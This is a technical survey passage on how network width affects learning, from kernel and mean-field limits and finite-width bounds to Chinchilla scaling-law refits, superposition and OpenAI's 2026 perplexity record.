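Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, put the two limits in one formula:

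$$f(x)=\alpha(m)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(\theta_i;x),$$

where $\phi$ is the output of one neuron. If all the neurons cooperate to change the network's output by 1, each has to change its own output by $1/(m\,\alpha(m))$.

| Factor $\alpha(m)$ | Change per neuron, $m=10{,}000$ | Change per neuron, $m=1{,}000{,}000$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/m$ | 1 | 1 | Mean-field |
| $1/\sqrt m$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | Kernel |

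With the factor $1/\sqrt m$, wider networks need ever smaller changes, and in the limit the features stay as they were. Chizat and colleagues prove that, if the neurons' starting outputs average to zero, the expected value of a measure of how far training departs from the linear approximation is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

This vanishes whenever $m\,\alpha(m)$ grows without bound. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$ the second term stays at 1, and the neurons keep moving however many there are.

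The kernel regime is also a special case of the mean-field equation. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) uses the factor $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant. For fixed output weights, and with time measured in suitable units, the network's error differs from that of a fixed kernel by at most order $t^2/\alpha$. A network can therefore start out as a kernel method and begin to learn features later.

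*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that, for networks with one hidden layer, the mean-field scaling is equivalent to μP, a set of scaling rules that preserve feature learning as networks widen. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) uses a single "richness" exponent to move between μP and the kernel scaling.

In the kernel limit, even a network with infinitely many neurons learns polynomials only one degree at a time as the amount of data grows, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' staircase. The same is true of a model with infinitely many random features. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for images got worse as they approached this limit, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. The remaining question is whether networks in the mean-field limit can learn more than finite networks can.

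### How wide a network must be to follow the limit

The mean-field equation describes a real network only if finitely many neurons stay close to the infinite distribution throughout training. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $D$ the number of parameters per neuron. Mei and colleagues (2018) bound the difference in risk, at every moment up to time $T$, by

$$C\,e^{CT}\,\sqrt{\max\{1/m,\ \eta\}}\;\Big[\sqrt{D+\log(m/\eta)}+z\Big],$$

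with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. The constant $C$ depends on how smooth and bounded the problem is. The width has to be much larger than $D$, and the step size much smaller than $1/D$. The number of samples, $T/\eta$, does not depend on width. Mei and colleagues (2019) remove $D$ from the width requirement and leave a term of order $e^{KT}/\sqrt m$, where $K$ is another such constant. If the output weights train too, $T$ becomes $T^3$ in the exponent.

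The exponential arises because small differences between the finite and infinite networks can compound throughout training. With $K=1$ and logarithms ignored, keeping the width term below 0.01 takes about 74,000 neurons for $T=1$ and about 4.9 trillion for $T=10$. For a hard target that depends on one direction and has information exponent $k_*$, training takes a time of order $d^{k_*/2}$, or 10,000 for $d=100$ inputs and $k_*=4$. At that training time, the formula gives a required width of about $10^{8690}$ neurons.

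Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, avoid the exponential for targets of this kind. With $m$ neurons and $n$ samples, they prove that the average distance between matching neurons in the two networks is at most of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(d,t)}{\min\{\sqrt m,\sqrt n\}}.$$

The theorem requires that the loss curve upward around each teacher neuron, and that a small disturbance to one neuron have little effect on the others on average. In the one-direction example, a neuron amplifies errors only in proportion to its own speed, so errors hardly grow during a long plateau, when the neurons hardly move. The network can then learn the target with a width and a sample size of $d$ to a power proportional to $k_*$.

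Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the gap at all times, however long training lasts. The curvature that pushes neurons apart is proportional to the error the network still makes, much like the term $h(u)$ that decides whether a split neuron can escape a spurious minimum. If the loss $\mathcal L_t$ of the infinite network falls fast enough for the total $\int\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt$ to stay below order $\log d$, the amplification stays polynomial in $d$. When the loss falls as $t^{-c}$, their bound is

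$$\mathbb E\big(f_m(x)-f_\infty(x)\big)^2\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{poly}(d)\;m^{-\min\{1,\,c/6\}} .$$

The total is finite only if $c$ exceeds 2. With $c=3$, using a hundred times as many neurons cuts the bound tenfold. Under these conditions, numbers of neurons, samples and steps polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ are enough to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. In Glasgow and Bruna's synthetic experiments, the loss often fell fast enough when the target corresponded to a smooth distribution of neurons. But a plateau much longer than $\log d$ breaks the condition, so this theorem does not replace the 2025 one.

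Both theorems show that when the infinite network learns a target, a finite one does too. Neither identifies all the targets that the infinite network learns, and Glasgow and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these targets were largely unknown for training with polynomial compute.

### Learnable at infinite width, computable at polynomial width

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) answers the corresponding question for a learner that does not use gradient descent. The networks have a fixed number of layers, bounded neurons and the mean-field factor $1/m$ at the output. The inputs are $d$ bits, each $\pm1$, and the target takes values between $-1$ and $1$.

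The learner is Bayesian. It starts from Gaussian random weights and reweights each setting of them by $e^{-m\beta\hat L}$, where $\hat L$ is the training loss and $\beta$ sets how strongly the data count. It then draws a network from the reweighted distribution. Vaintrob and Hänni measure a target's complexity by its reduced entropy,

$$s(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{m\to\infty}\;-\frac1m\,\log\Pr\big[\text{a random width-}m\text{ network has risk at most }\varepsilon\big].$$

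If $s=5$, a random network of a thousand neurons reaches that risk with probability roughly $e^{-5000}$. Harder targets have larger $s$, but $s$ is always at most polynomial in $2^d$, because a big enough network can memorize all $2^d$ inputs.

For a family of targets, one for each $d$, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that these statements are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network learns the targets from polynomially many samples.
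- A network of polynomial width learns them from polynomially many samples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes them with an error that vanishes as $d$ grows.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial in $d$.

"Polynomial" means at most a fixed power of $d$, with an exponent that can depend on the number of layers.

One part of the proof copies a small network into a wide one. Suppose a network with 50 neurons per layer computes the target from 100 inputs. Divide the neurons in each layer of the wide network into 50 groups, and have every neuron in a group copy the same neuron of the small network. At most 151 numbers per neuron must be close to particular values, and the remaining weights can stay random because their effects nearly cancel. The number of constrained values per neuron therefore depends on the size of the small network, not on the width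 of the large one, so $s$ is small.

Vaintrob and Hänni also go the other way, from an infinite network to a finite one. The learned features may be spread thinly over many directions, so sampling a few neurons may not be enough. They therefore rank the directions by their share of the layer's activity. The shares add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 directions can have a share of 0.001 or more, however wide the network is. They sample enough neurons to reproduce the directions with large shares and replace everything else with fresh random noise. If $s$ is polynomial, the resulting network has polynomial width and its output is close to the infinite network's at every input, not just on average.

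That match also explains why the infinite network generalizes. Its function is always close to one that a polynomial-size network computes, and polynomially many samples are enough to keep training loss close to population risk for all such networks at once. Conversely, training on $n$ samples can shift the distribution of weights by at most a polynomial in $n$ and $d$ per neuron. If a shift this small is enough to find the target, $s$ must be polynomial, and a small network for the target exists.

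Small networks cannot compute most functions. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to label every string of 20 bits with $+1$ or $-1$, while a network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each has at most $2^{320{,}000}$ settings. An infinitely wide network can express all of these labelings. But by the theorem, as $d$ grows, this learner cannot learn a target from polynomially many samples, even at infinite width, if only networks of super-polynomial size can compute that target.

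### What the theorem leaves open for SGD

The theorem is about the number of samples needed, not computing time. For example, a network with on the order of 50 neurons can compute the parity of 50 out of 100 bits, so targets of this kind are learnable in Vaintrob and Hänni's sense. But under the statistical-query bound of Edelman and colleagues, gradient descent can learn this parity only if the product of parameters, steps and data exceeds roughly $5\times10^{28}$. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find the Bayesian distribution, and this example suggests that SGD often cannot.

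The proof assumes bounded neurons, which excludes the ReLU, and takes the mean-field limit from earlier work. It compares infinite width with polynomial width and leaves the finite widths in between to a companion paper. Vaintrob and Hänni note that a polynomial-width network is, up to rounding, a small circuit, but they do not state a theorem about circuits because their construction does not preserve depth.

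The equivalence also treats all polynomial widths alike, whether $d^2$ or $d^{10}$, so the theorem is compatible with large gains from width below the infinite limit, such as those on Ren and colleagues' targets.

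## Language models: size, data and loss

A developer who trains a language model has to pick one size and pay for it, and Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem does not help with choosing a width. A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with a four-word sentence about liking chocolate, in which the model is given the first three words and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the fourth. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 8%, and a loss of 2.4 to 9%.

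### More tokens than parameters

Language models have grown for years and their loss has kept falling, but most of them are not overparameterized, because they have far fewer parameters than training tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers have since used even more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models are trained up to 100 times past the point that Hoffmann and co-workers recommended. If that factor refers to tokens per parameter, these models are trained on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

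A language model could still have more parameters than its target function needs, but this can't be checked because nobody knows the smallest network that predicts text as well as possible. The falling loss is only weak evidence that the models are still too small, because extra neurons also helped students that were already as wide as their teachers.

### A fitted law with three terms

Hoffmann and co-workers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results in a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

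$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The last three rows of the table show the results of both fits for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

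| | Published fit | Corrected refit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size term, example | 0.360 | 0.357 |
| Data term, example | 0.477 | 0.356 |
| Predicted loss, example | 2.531 | 2.530 |

Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the error so small that their software stopped searching too early. This also made the published constants look implausibly precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such narrow error margins would have required about 600,000 training runs. The main text of Hoffmann's paper also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

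The two fits agree on the example's loss and on how much of it comes from limited size, but the published fit attributes 0.12 to limited data that the refit counts as unavoidable. For a model as large as Chinchilla, the recommended ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter with the published constants and about 20 with the refit, which matches Hoffmann's two other methods. Even in the refit, $B$ is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates such problems to the "Rashomon effect", a statistician's term for quite different models fitting the same data about equally well.

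### What a larger model gains

With the refit and 20 billion tokens, increasing only the number of parameters gives:

| Parameters | Size term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 0.281 | 2.454 |
| 4 billion | 0.221 | 2.393 |
| 8 billion | 0.173 | 2.346 |
| 16 billion | 0.136 | 2.309 |

Each doubling of the parameter count removes about 21% of the size term. The first doubling lowers the loss by about 0.08 and the fourth by about 0.04. Halving the size term takes 7.3 times as many parameters. Without more data, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.173.

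Training compute is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. For a fixed budget $C$, the lowest loss comes from

$$N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}=C^{0.51},\qquad L-E\propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}=C^{-0.18},$$

so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, and ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above $E$. Ren and colleagues' additive model leads to the same kind of balance between width and training time.

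The formula failed on the runs with the most parameters relative to their data. Five models had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them had losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain this and left the five out of their main fit. The law is therefore well supported for models with plenty of data, but not for models with more parameters than tokens.

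### Is the size term an approximation error?

The three terms resemble the parts of the risk decomposition, with $E$ corresponding to the unavoidable risk $R^*$, the size term to the approximation error and the data term to the estimation error. The size term may not be purely approximation error, however, because Hoffmann's team measured only trained networks. It could include the effect of functions that a smaller network can represent but that training did not find.

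In Ren and colleagues' additive model, discussed earlier, a narrow student cannot represent the weaker components, so its size term would be a true approximation error. In the sparse parity problem, three neurons can express the target, and the others only help training find it. Fitting a formula to final losses does not separate these cases, but large trained networks often compress well, which suggests that training is part of what limits small ones.

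Larger models may also train faster, as the wide students in Livni and colleagues' experiment did. The formula offers some evidence that smaller models are not merely slower, because its size term does not depend on $D$. A model that was merely slow should catch up given more tokens, since more tokens also mean more training steps. This evidence depends on the formula being accurate, however, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, that law's error in predicting models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the three-term law's (0.47 against 1.48). For the most distant predictions in the same collection, the two laws did about equally well.

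The exponents also depend on which parameters are counted. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-workers at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, whereas Hoffmann's team found about $C^{0.50}$. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the conflict to the embeddings, a table with one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which the 2020 study left out of its count. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table holds about 80% of the parameters in a small model with 4 layers and a width of 256, but only about 3% in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Leaving it out therefore lowers the count by a much larger fraction for small models than for large ones, which changes the fitted exponent. The 2024 study trained a set of tiny models and got close to either exponent just by changing which parameters it counted.

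### Widening a network and changing nothing else

The number of parameters, $N$, depends on both width and depth. In a transformer, the design used in most language models, width is the number of values that each layer passes on for every token, and the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width at a fixed depth therefore roughly quadruples $N$. If the refit held for models of that shape, the size term would fall by 38%.

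In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths on image and language tasks, with a scaling that keeps the hidden neurons learning features at every width. Early in training, the networks had nearly the same loss and made the same predictions on individual examples. This lasted throughout training on an easy image task, but on harder tasks, including language modeling, the narrow networks fell behind as training went on.

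Part of the gap between narrow and wide networks came from the random starting weights. Vyas and colleagues reduced it by averaging the predictions of several narrow networks, but the average still did worse than one wide network. The extra width therefore also gave a better function on average, unlike the surplus neurons in random-feature regression without a penalty. This is probably the most direct support for the richer-function explanation in realistic networks, although it is unclear whether the narrow networks could not express the better function or did not find it.

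The result also suggests that extra neurons help little while a network is still learning things a narrow one can learn too, and that their benefit appears late in training and on hard tasks. This would be expected if networks learn the easier parts of the target first.

### Features that share dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation of the size exponent. A language model has to represent far more features (tokens, topics, grammatical roles) than it has dimensions. It can give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap, which is known as superposition. The overlaps cause errors because a feature that is present looks a little like others that are not.

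These errors shrink as the model gets wider because the squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions is $1/m$ on average, or 0.001 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00025 for a width of 4,000. If the loss comes mainly from overlaps, it should fall in proportion to $1/m$, almost regardless of how common each feature is. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped in a small artificial model, and found that the loss fell this way when the overlap was strong. When the overlap was weak, the model kept the most common features and dropped the others. The loss then depended on the dropped features, and followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did.

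Open language models turned out to have strong superposition, and their loss fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. This is reasonably consistent with Hoffmann's law. The refit's size term falls as $m^{-1.04}$ if depth grows in proportion to width, so that $N$ grows as $m^3$, but only as $m^{-0.70}$ if depth stays fixed.

An exponent near 1 is not strong evidence for overlapping features in particular, because Barron's bound on the approximation error also falls as $1/m$, and so does the gap between finite and infinite networks in Mei and colleagues' mean-field analysis. The evidence that real models have overlapping features supports the argument more strongly than the exponent does.

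"Richer" means something different in each case. In the additive model, a wider student learns components that the narrow one lacks entirely. Under strong superposition, the narrow model already has all the features, and a wider one gets closer to the target by representing them with less interference. A real model might combine the two, with common features that interfere with each other and rare ones left out.

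### Thirteen models on one test set

Hoffmann's models are small by current standards, and the companies that train the largest models had mostly kept their losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, and use it in shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The values are for base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants.

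GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. These losses can't be compared with the 2.5 in the example above, which comes from different text.

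The loss fell unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a news summary written by AI.

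Some doubts about the record concern the measurement. The main worry in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token even if the predictions are no better. The held-out sample is also small. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may favor them. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 models with published weights, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and text written after all of them were trained. Their losses on code, web pages and other material were strongly correlated, so the choice of code probably matters little.

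Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In Ivanov's data, newer models scored higher on an index of benchmark scores than older models with the same loss, and this improvement was about half as fast as that of the best open models overall. This is an advantage when studying whether larger networks learn better functions, because loss measures how well a model learned its original task without the effects of later training.

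### How much of the fall came from size

Under the three-term law, size alone cannot easily explain the break of 2026. The law predicts diminishing returns, so the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, a hypothetical figure, then making the loss fall seven times as fast from the same level would require compute to grow by $4^7$, or about 16,000-fold, a year.

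The calculation assumes steady growth before the break, which is doubtful. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released two years' worth of research improvements at once, followed by several increases in compute that it could already afford. On this account, the factor of seven compares a period of catching up with one of little scaling. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact. Anthropic's curve gives it some support. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and its acceleration is less clear, though the two companies use different test data.

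GPT-4.5, one of the 13 models, comes close to a test of size. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than OpenAI's other models from around the same time, as the size term predicts. The later GPT-5.5 scored about the same, perhaps by means other than size. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, or the number of parameters and tokens, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gains came from size.

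Patel and Han tried to do part of this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two. Recipes and data contributed almost independently. At the largest budget, $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, using the newer data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and using the newer recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much, for a combined factor of about 44. If that factor carried over to loss, the refit would predict that the loss above $E$ falls by about half with no increase in compute.

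There are good reasons to be cautious about that extrapolation. The budget is roughly 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Patel and Han also had to score the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses can't be fairly compared between models trained on different data. They expect clean data to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for low-quality text. They also argue that better recipes probably helped most by making larger training runs possible, since they prevent the numerical failures and memory shortages that stop a big model from training. A comparison at a fixed small budget doesn't measure that contribution, and on a chart of loss against size it would look like an effect of size.
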